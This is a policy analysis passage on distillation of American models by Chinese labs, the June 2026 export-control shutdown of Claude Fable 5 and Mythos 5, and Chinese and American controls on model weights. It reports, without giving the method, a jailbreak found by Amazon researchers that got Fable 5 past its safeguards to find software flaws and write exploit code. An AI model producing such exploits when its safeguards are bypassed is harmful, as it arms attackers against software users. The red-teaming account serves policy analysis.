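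Test scores alone cannot show how much distillation has helped, because, as SCSP notes, they do not separate its effect from a developer's own progress. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues looked for models that misidentify themselves as another model. Such errors can show where some training text came from, but not how much that text improved the model. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, researchers at IAPS think distillation has probably helped Chinese models stay within about eight months of American ones, but they do not estimate how long the lag would be without it.

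The experiments and Epoch AI's estimate suggest that distillation is a valuable shortcut, but not that it is the core of Chinese development, as the agencies describe it. This evidence fits the view of the two people who spoke to Reuters better than the official's.

### What would happen without new American answers

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question for anyone who wants to slow China by closing access is how far behind Chinese models would be without American help. They count distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and bought practice tasks as such help, but think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and be comparatively easy to stop.

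When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, which is good evidence that new answers have value. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers waiting for stronger companies' breakthroughs. A White House memorandum of April 2026 concluded that distilled models do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

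*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that cutting Chinese developers off from American models would do little harm. The largest gains now come from training a model on its own attempts, and DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason this way without any worked examples, though the result was less efficient and somewhat erratic. Chinese experts could also write new examples, as American developers already pay experts to do.

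Developers would then mainly need more money and time. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 worked solutions of 20,000 tokens each. At Claude Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, each solution would cost $1, or $100,000 in total. Human experts charging $50 per solution would cost $5 million. A large company could easily pay that, but finding the experts and checking their work would take much longer than sending requests to Claude.

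Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of data from their own products. Developers could still train on the answers they had already collected and use open-weight models as teachers. These substitutes could produce weaker students, since *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that a much stronger teacher generally produces a better student. But Lambert reports that developers of open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller one is often better.

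A Chinese developer that lost access to American models would probably fall further behind in fields where only the newest American models are strong than in fields where good open models already exist. It depends on American models' answers, but much less than it depends on chips, because it can hire experts to replace the answers but not the chips.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that private defences will not deter Chinese laboratories, and calls for sanctions, starting with export restrictions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. These restrictions could make it harder for the companies to get chips, but would not by themselves stop someone else from passing on Claude's answers to them. An American supplier could keep its best models for its own products or a few trusted customers, as Epoch AI suggests, but it would lose much of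 the revenue that pays for the next model. Interconnects doubts that any leading laboratory will give up its API soon.

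## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In 2025 Anthropic chose to stop selling Claude to Chinese-owned companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a much broader restriction, ordering Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide three days after releasing them.

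The United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Fable 5 was available again within three weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. People still disagree about whether the episode gave other countries a good reason to avoid American models.

### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

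| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | An executive order creates a voluntary government review of advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter arrives at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic shuts both models down |
| 26 June | A second letter exempts "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only |
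| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocks the technique that prompted the order in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. At first, subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on the model.

### The security dispute

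The letter did not specify the government's security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

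David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior official told Politico that the White House acted only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. When it repeated the test, its older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases.

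Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the eventual fix fits its account. The new filter passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could already find the same flaws. If so, the filter removed little danger that older models did not also pose. The government's better argument is that on 12 June it could not rule out a wider jailbreak. The underlying model can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and a wider jailbreak might have given those abilities to anyone. That risk would justify a short pause for testing more easily than a 19-day shutdown.

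Some critics suspected another motive for the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that the June order continued a campaign against Anthropic. Two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which weakens that argument, though OpenAI did not have to withdraw a model its customers were already using.

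### Whether using a model is an export

American export law covers technology as well as goods. If an engineer in Boston shows a French colleague controlled drawings of an engine, the law can treat this as sending the drawings to France, even though they never leave the building. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The Commerce Department applied the same idea to Fable 5 by treating a foreign person's use of the model as a transfer of it, although the weights stayed on Anthropic's computers.

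The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular product. Just Security notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors to China. The letters take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually requires.

Lawyers dispute whether using a model counts as a transfer of technology. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable 5 user receives only answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the Commerce Department said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the department had also advised, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software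 is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

The government could argue that access is equivalent to release because it allows distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that under the rules, deemed exports don't include the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein considers another argument, that some answers could themselves be controlled technology if they help somebody build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers.

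The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about those users, but it found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied within hours of receiving the letter, so doubts about the letter's legality did not keep the service running.

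### Sorting users by nationality

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not the user's nationality. The order covered, for example, a Canadian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa, but not an American or a permanent resident in the same office.

Business accounts make the problem harder. If an American software company sends requests from 5,000 of its customers to Fable 5 through one access key, Anthropic sees a single American account, and only the software company could find out who those customers are.

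The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers the company needed to fix the jailbreak. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that as many as 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. But the order did not apply to those with citizenship or permanent residence.

Better identity checks would make such orders easier to carry out. In June the government could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans, which gave it a strong reason to settle quickly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* later advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to control access by nationality. If suppliers introduce such controls, a future order could spare American users, and the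 government would lose less by keeping it in force.

### What customers lost

Customers who used the two models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds lost access at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses' automated work stopped mid-task. But most Fable 5 users could switch to Opus 4.8, which accepted requests in the same format from the same account.

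Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the shutdown as a natural experiment. She followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 through Anthropic's Claude Code app and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Her data were pull requests (proposed changes to a program) on GitHub. Claude Code can record in each one which model helped write it.

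| | Fable 5 available, 9–12 June | Shutdown | After the return, 2–15 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that named Fable 5 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

During the shutdown, 74.6% of the pull requests named Opus 4.8. That model scored 69.2% on a standard coding test, against 80.0% for Fable 5, but the developers' output hardly changed. The share of their pull requests accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the shutdown, a difference that could be due to chance. Each developer opened about 5.0 pull requests a day during the shutdown, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5's release.

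This is good evidence that the developers kept working, but weaker evidence that the two models were equally useful. In a sample that Hua checked, 95% of the pull requests had been accepted by their own authors, so acceptance is weak evidence of quality. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, and a company that had spent six months adapting its prompts and tests to it would have had more to redo.

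Organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend computer networks probably lost more, because they had chosen it for abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. The exemption of 26 June restored access for a group of American organisations that run or protect critical infrastructure. Four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including the foreign ones, so allied defenders waited longer than American ones.

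### Whether users moved to other suppliers

Hua's study could not identify moves to rival models, but traffic on the routing service OpenRouter gives some indication of them. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) uses daily figures for 446 models to estimate each developer's weekly share of the tokens users sent.

| Week in June 2026 | All tokens, trillions | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's tokens, trillions |
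|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15, release and shutdown | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

The post concludes that Anthropic lost ground mainly to the Chinese developer Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 model came out at about the same time. But it measures the loss from a week when many people were trying Fable 5. Anthropic's traffic in the last week of June was more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5's release. Its share fell by 1.5 percentage points over the same period because the rest of the market grew faster.

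The dates also suggest that GLM-5.2 would have attracted users without the shutdown. Z.ai offered the model to its own subscribers on 13 June and released the weights on 16 June, according to Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026). Before the shutdown, OpenRouter users sent about 63 billion tokens a day to Z.ai's older GLM-5.1. In the three days after the shutdown, with only that model available, they sent between 36 and 50 billion a day. Two of those days were a weekend, but Monday's figure was also below normal. Traffic to the two models then jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June and 600 billion the next day, before settling at about 330 billion a day.

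Z.ai's share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 2% to 7%. The post's weekly table starts from zero, apparently because it leaves out GLM-5.1. The new model cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5, which was a reason to try it regardless of what the US government did. The shutdown may have brought it extra attention, but these figures cannot show how much, because they count tokens and do not track users between models. They also leave out everyone who bought directly from Anthropic.

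The OpenRouter figures end before Fable 5 returned, so evidence of a recovery must come from other sources. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of American businesses in its data paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 points from June, and that 43.8% did in August. On another routing service, run by Vercel, Anthropic had more than 60% of spending every month from December 2025 to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Willison's *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the order slowed Anthropic's growth in June, but that its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

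Customers returned to Anthropic more readily than they returned to Fable 5. In Hua's data, the model's share of pull requests recovered to only about a third of its earlier level. Hua had selected developers who tried Fable 5 in its first three days, when curiosity was highest, so some decline was likely anyway. The model also returned with tighter filters and usage limits. In late July, Anthropic launched the cheaper Opus 5, which soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending.

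### Responses abroad

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The European Union stressed the importance of digital sovereignty. An Emirati minister, Omran Sharaf, told Axios it was "too early to tell" what the order would mean for American technology abroad. In the same week, the State Department announced that 35 countries had signed an American declaration on AI, so official opinion was mixed.

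Several developers used the episode to advertise their own systems. Z.ai promised "technical access without borders" with GLM-5.2. The Japanese company Sakana AI said its Fugu Ultra system offered frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen two days after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the US order. The order may have influenced their timing and wording, but Z.ai must have trained its model earlier, and Rio's project had probably started before 12 June. Sakana's Fugu is a small model that coordinates other models, so its users still depend on the suppliers of those models.

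Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote on the day Fable 5 returned, when it was too early to know whether any budget or contract would follow. They cite national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but developers in both countries had adopted Qwen before the order. In April, Britain had begun a £500 million programme to invest in domestic AI companies. Spending on AI independence was already rising, so later budgets or purchases are evidence of the order's effect only if they can be tied to it.

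The later sales figures do not settle the question either. Ramp's data cover American businesses, while the loss of trust would be greatest among foreign governments, which often take more than a year to change suppliers. Qatar's agreement in November to take up to 300,000 American chips shows that one government still wanted American hardware, but not that it would rely on a hosted American model for essential work.

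### Whether allies should avoid American models

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that every foreign government and business learned from the order that depending on American AI is a risk. The US government published no criteria for the restriction and at first made no exception for allies. A hospital in Lyon did nothing to cause the shutdown and could not have avoided it through good conduct. Woodward and Rogoyski expect such uses of power to drive customers towards alternatives, and to do so faster if they are repeated.

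The legal scholar Théodore Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode*. He accepts that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate, but argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. The facts support him on intent, since the order concerned two models with unusual cyber abilities, Americans lost access too, and the government lifted the controls once it had accepted a fix. A user who left American suppliers altogether because of this episode might have to use worse models every day to avoid a rare interruption.

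But a customer in an allied country loses access whether or not the government meant to cut it off, and a later government could use the same power on purpose. The episode therefore gives foreign users a good reason to prepare a substitute, especially for work that cannot stop for three weeks, but a much weaker reason to stop using American models for everything else.

### The executive order and GPT-5.6

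President Trump's order of 2 June invited developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and said it was not creating a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government used export law to require Anthropic to obtain a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be when a developer knows the government may respond with a licence requirement.

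On 26 June, OpenAI complied with a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised the government for "picking winners and losers". OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and released the models more widely in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026). Anthropic has since promised to give officials early access to models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards.

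These arrangements make another sudden withdrawal less likely, because officials can raise objections before anyone has built on a model. They may also make foreign customers wait longer for new models, but a delay is much less disruptive than a shutdown because existing programs keep running. A jailbreak can still appear after release, as it did with Fable 5. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States still lacked a standard way to judge such a problem and a proportionate remedy for it. The "is informed" letter remains quick and easy to use.

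### Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy for dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski think that no country other than the United States and China can realistically keep pace at the frontier of AI. They propose that other states combine several cheaper protections. They recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. They want governments to store the weights themselves, own enough computers to run them, and regularly practise switching over. Governments should also, in their view, negotiate guarantees of access, share computing centres with their neighbours, train specialists and keep up ordinary cyber security.

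Their cost estimates are rough. The last column below applies each measure to a shutdown like the one in June.

| Measure | Estimated cost | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National computers for running open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Essential services continue on a weaker model |
| Fine-tuned national models | Under $10 million each | Some help, mainly with local languages |
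| Testing centres and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Users know in advance which substitute is good enough |

Running Kimi K3 on rented chips is an affordable fallback. Renting 64 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1.7 million a year, though a whole government would need many such systems. This fallback would not have helped most Fable 5 users in June, because they could switch to Opus 4.8 at almost no cost. It would matter far more if an order covered all of Anthropic's models, or those of every American supplier.

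The fallback is weakest in cybersecurity, the field that caused the shutdown. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on exploiting 41 flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. It never gained full control, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws on average. It broke through a simulated company network in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. Some defensive work, such as sorting security alerts, does not need a frontier model, but a country that wants to find serious flaws before its enemies do would still be worse off without Mythos 5.

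Using one American and one Chinese supplier protects against an order from either government, but many American allies will not trust a Chinese host with sensitive work. A European supplier such as Mistral or a stored copy of a Chinese model is more realistic for them, though running the copy would probably still require American chips.

Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and compensation. This addresses the cause of the June shutdown more directly than spare computers do, since a customer's contract with Anthropic cannot bind the American government. A guarantee could prevent careless harm, for example by requiring officials to consult allies before they send a letter. It would be less reliable in a serious security crisis, when the United States might decide that breaking a promise would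 do less harm than keeping it. Europe faced the same uncertainty over GPS and built its own system, Galileo, but few countries can build their own frontier AI.

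## Controls on model weights: China's 2026 draft and American proposals

The US government could end access to Claude Fable 5 within hours because the weights stayed on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Nobody can end access to weights that a developer has published, but both China and the United States have looked for ways to control open-weight models. In October 2026 China proposed requiring its developers to get a licence before releasing their largest models. American proposals mostly aim to keep those models out of the United States.

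### What Announcement No. 48 covers

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) published the proposal as Announcement No. 48 and invited comments until 15 November.

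A large AI model's core technology, which would include its weights, needs a licence if the model meets any one of three tests. The magazine writer Rong Zhihui (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists them:

- Training the model took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- The model has at least 2 trillion weights.
- The model's abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so it meets the second test, which concerns size. It probably doesn't meet the first, which requires 10^26 training operations. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per weight in use for each token of training text. K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so Moonshot would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and developers of open models have typically reported using 15 to 40 trillion. Reinforcement learning would add to K3's total.

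Under the third test, a model's status can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model ranks eighth in the world when its developer finishes it in March. If five better ones appear by July, it drops to thirteenth, and the developer can export it freely unless it meets one of the other tests. Developers would need to know which ranking counts, since a model can come fourth on one leaderboard and fifteenth on another.

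Stricter rules would apply to models trained on sensitive Chinese data, whatever their size. Developers could not export a model trained on "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese law, and would need a licence for one trained on "important data", the class below it.

The ministries exempted technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so anyone can keep copying them. The controls could restrict only K3's successors and whatever Moonshot has not published, such as its training data. Rong notes that Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion weights but is closed, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

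A commerce ministry spokesperson explained in an interview how the rules would treat other ways of selling a model abroad (CCTV News, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The table applies these answers to a Brazilian bank that wants a new Chinese model above the thresholds.

| How the bank gets the model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | No export licence |
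| From a copy in the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| From an unpublished copy on the bank's servers | Ordinary licence |
| By download, when the developer first publishes the weights | Automatic licence for the developer |
| By download, after publication | No export licence |

### What an automatic licence might permit

Under China's existing rules, the commerce ministry has up to 30 working days to decide whether to allow an export of restricted technology. After the exporter signs a contract, the ministry has up to 15 more working days to issue the licence. The spokesperson said open-source releases of AI technology would instead get automatic licences, so developers could in most cases export as soon as they reported the release.

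If the ministry grants licences readily, a developer would fill in a form and publish its weights much as before, and the ministry would know about each large release in advance. But requiring a licence also lets officials refuse a release. In a crisis, they might only have to stop issuing licences automatically, which is easier than writing a new law.

How the ministry defines "open source" could matter too. Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement, and the usual definition of open-source software rules out such conditions. If the ministry adopted that strict definition, a successor to K3 on the same terms might need an ordinary licence from the ministry. DeepSeek released V4 under a licence with almost no conditions, so the strict definition would be less of a concern for it.

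A temporary rule suggests how the system may work. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register before they transfer ownership to a foreign party, license the technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These details are easier to give for a sale than for a file anyone can download.

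DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV. Cailian Press' *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers recent and some forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) describes the registrations as state approval, but the announcement requires only registration. Z.ai had also released the weights of its GLM-5.3 model by that date, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Companies could evidently still release models in the first week, although these cases don't show how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

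The ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. They published their previous draft in January 2025 and the final version that July (covered in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). At that pace, they would issue the new catalogue in spring 2027. The registration rule applies until they issue it.

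### Why Beijing might prefer hosted access

In the summer, Chinese regulators consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) about a stricter plan, which would limit foreign downloads of model weights but still let foreign customers use the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The strictest option was to bar public release of the most advanced models, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

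Such a plan would make foreign users more dependent on China, because they could no longer keep copies of new models. The Chinese government would then have the kind of power that the US government used over Claude Fable 5 in June.

If Chinese developers offered only hosted access to their models, many foreign customers would refuse it, and some would switch to American or European open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes an interview with Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, who said that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market at all, because "people just don't accept your API". Chinese companies also warned regulators that they could lose users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

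The October draft also fits the dependence theory poorly, because it gives open releases one of the easiest routes. The simpler, official explanation for leaving out hosted access is that the rules cover the movement of restricted technology out of China, and an API customer receives only answers. American lawyers made the same argument about Fable 5. It has the same weakness in both countries, since a rival can use the answers for distillation.

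### Security, acquisitions and bargaining

Officials gave security as their main reason for the AI controls. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that writes and alters malicious code by itself, and would restrict technology that helps people find software flaws. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) points to growing concern in Beijing about the hacking abilities of Chinese models. Anthropic's Mythos had shown how advanced such abilities could become, and criminals could use a published Chinese equivalent against Chinese companies as easily as against American ones.

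An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that there is less reason to worry because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a dangerous scale, and the United States, which has it, already has stronger models of its own. This argument is good for K3, which needs at least 20 AI chips, but weaker for the smaller models that developers later make from it. A criminal group could also rent enough chips for a few days.

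The sale of Manus probably also influenced the draft. Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 China ordered the companies to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it would remain independent. The October announcement specifically requires registration in three situations, two of which involve a transfer of ownership or control to foreigners, so officials apparently had such deals in mind. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, who says the catalogue should stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology.

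China could also use the draft as leverage in talks about American chip controls, though the ministry denied aiming it at any country. Fear of losing companies and technology explains more of the draft than a wish to bind foreign users does, because it accounts for the solar and biomedical items, the ownership rules and the favourable treatment of open releases.

### Whether Chinese developers will keep releasing weights

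China has strong reasons to keep its models open. Cheung and Wang first cite its shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Developers elsewhere improve published models at their own expense, which partly offsets the shortage. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to these models, and government offices, banks and the military can run them offline on secret data.

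Open models also support China's diplomacy. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help developing countries use AI. The October draft offers the organization's members extra help with technology exports. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that accept open models will also accept the technical standards that come with them. That may be optimistic, because African and Asian developers have switched easily between Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

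Some legal scholars want much firmer limits. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed at a court roundtable in May that developers should only have to notify the government about basic models, while frontier models would undergo a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Under Chen's proposal, developers would generally not publish technology that bears on national security. Huang Li would forbid the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The October draft uses a milder version of this approach, since a frontier model can still get an automatic licence.

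Chinese companies may close some models for commercial reasons before the government restricts them. ByteDance already keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max to sell access through its API. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted to release full weights and managers who wanted more API revenue. Whether foreign users get the next Qwen weights therefore depends on Alibaba's commercial interests as well as Beijing's export rules.

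### The 2025 diffusion rule and its exemption

The United States considered controls on weights first. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as China's draft. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes this requirement as part of a larger plan that also limited chip exports and access to cloud computing and tried to prevent the theft of weights.

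The controls exempted published weights. They also exempted closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, because there is little point in restricting a model when anyone can download a better one. Each strong open release, including a Chinese one, could therefore free some American closed models from control.

Under the rule, an American developer could therefore have published a model of any size without a licence, and publication would have ended the controls on it. The Chinese draft would require a Chinese developer to get a licence before publishing a model above the thresholds.

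The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, two days before its main requirements were due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. Their conclusion is fair for published weights, which American export rules still generally don't restrict, but too strong for closed models, since the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 a year later with a letter to one company. Export controls also apply only to what leaves the United States, so they don't stop Americans from downloading Chinese models.

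### Government purchasing and the Entity List

The simplest American measure is to ban government use of Chinese models. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from state devices in January 2025, and other states followed. The defence authorisation law for 2026 required the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek and certain other Chinese developers, with exceptions for purposes such as research. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would impose a similar ban on other federal agencies.

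These bans have a firm legal basis because governments can choose what they buy. The bans can also influence private companies. Suppose a software company earns 15% of its revenue from federal contracts and saves 3% of its costs by using a Chinese model. If the contracts forbid Chinese models throughout its products, the company will probably stop using the model. But the government can enforce this only if it knows which models the products contain. A contractor may not realise that a coding assistant it bought was built on Kimi, which is one argument for the country-of-origin labels that people in Washington were discussing by July 2026.

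Lawfare describes proposals to put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List or impose financial sanctions on them. The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a company, but not what they get from it. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the list in January 2025. This made it harder for the company to buy American chips and may have affected the quality of its models, but Zhipu has since released several generations of GLM weights that Americans can download.

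Lawfare argues that tighter export controls can be counterproductive, because a company that cannot get resources from abroad has to rely more on the Chinese government and follow its priorities. Something similar happened with Nvidia's chips. But the argument doesn't show that the controls do the United States more harm than good, since a company short of chips may be slower to produce its next model as well as more loyal to Beijing.

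Financial sanctions would affect American hosts more, since they generally forbid Americans to do business with the listed company. If the Treasury sanctioned Moonshot, for example, large cloud companies could no longer sign the agreement they need to sell access to K3, and would probably have to withdraw the model. Sanctions would affect a host of DeepSeek V4 less, because it needs no agreement with DeepSeek and owes it nothing.

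### Liability for hosting Chinese models

Congress could also make cloud companies liable for harm caused by the Chinese models they host. Suppose a host earns $2 million a year from a model and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of having to pay $300 million in damages. The expected cost is $3 million a year, so the host would drop the model even though it thinks an accident is very unlikely.

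The effect would depend on the host's size. A large cloud company has the assets to pay damages and a reputation to protect. A small company with few assets might accept the risk, because it could go bankrupt without paying in full. Customers could also run the model themselves or move to hosts abroad, where they would have less protection if something went wrong.

Liability would be easier to defend if it depended on what the host did. A law could require hosts to test for known security flaws and protect customers' data, regardless of who developed the model. This would address much of the danger from careless hosting. It would not satisfy people who think Chinese models may contain hidden triggers, because no test can rule those out.

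### A download ban and the First Amendment

The most drastic proposal would stop Americans from obtaining the weights. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. The bill was worded broadly enough to cover a person who downloaded DeepSeek's weights, and it carried penalties of up to 20 years in prison. It has not become law.

A president would have trouble imposing such a ban without Congress. The emergency powers law behind most American sanctions does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials", and judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Lawyers would argue about whether weights qualify, since they are numbers that people use but do not read.

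A ban passed by Congress would still be subject to the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as to speak. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

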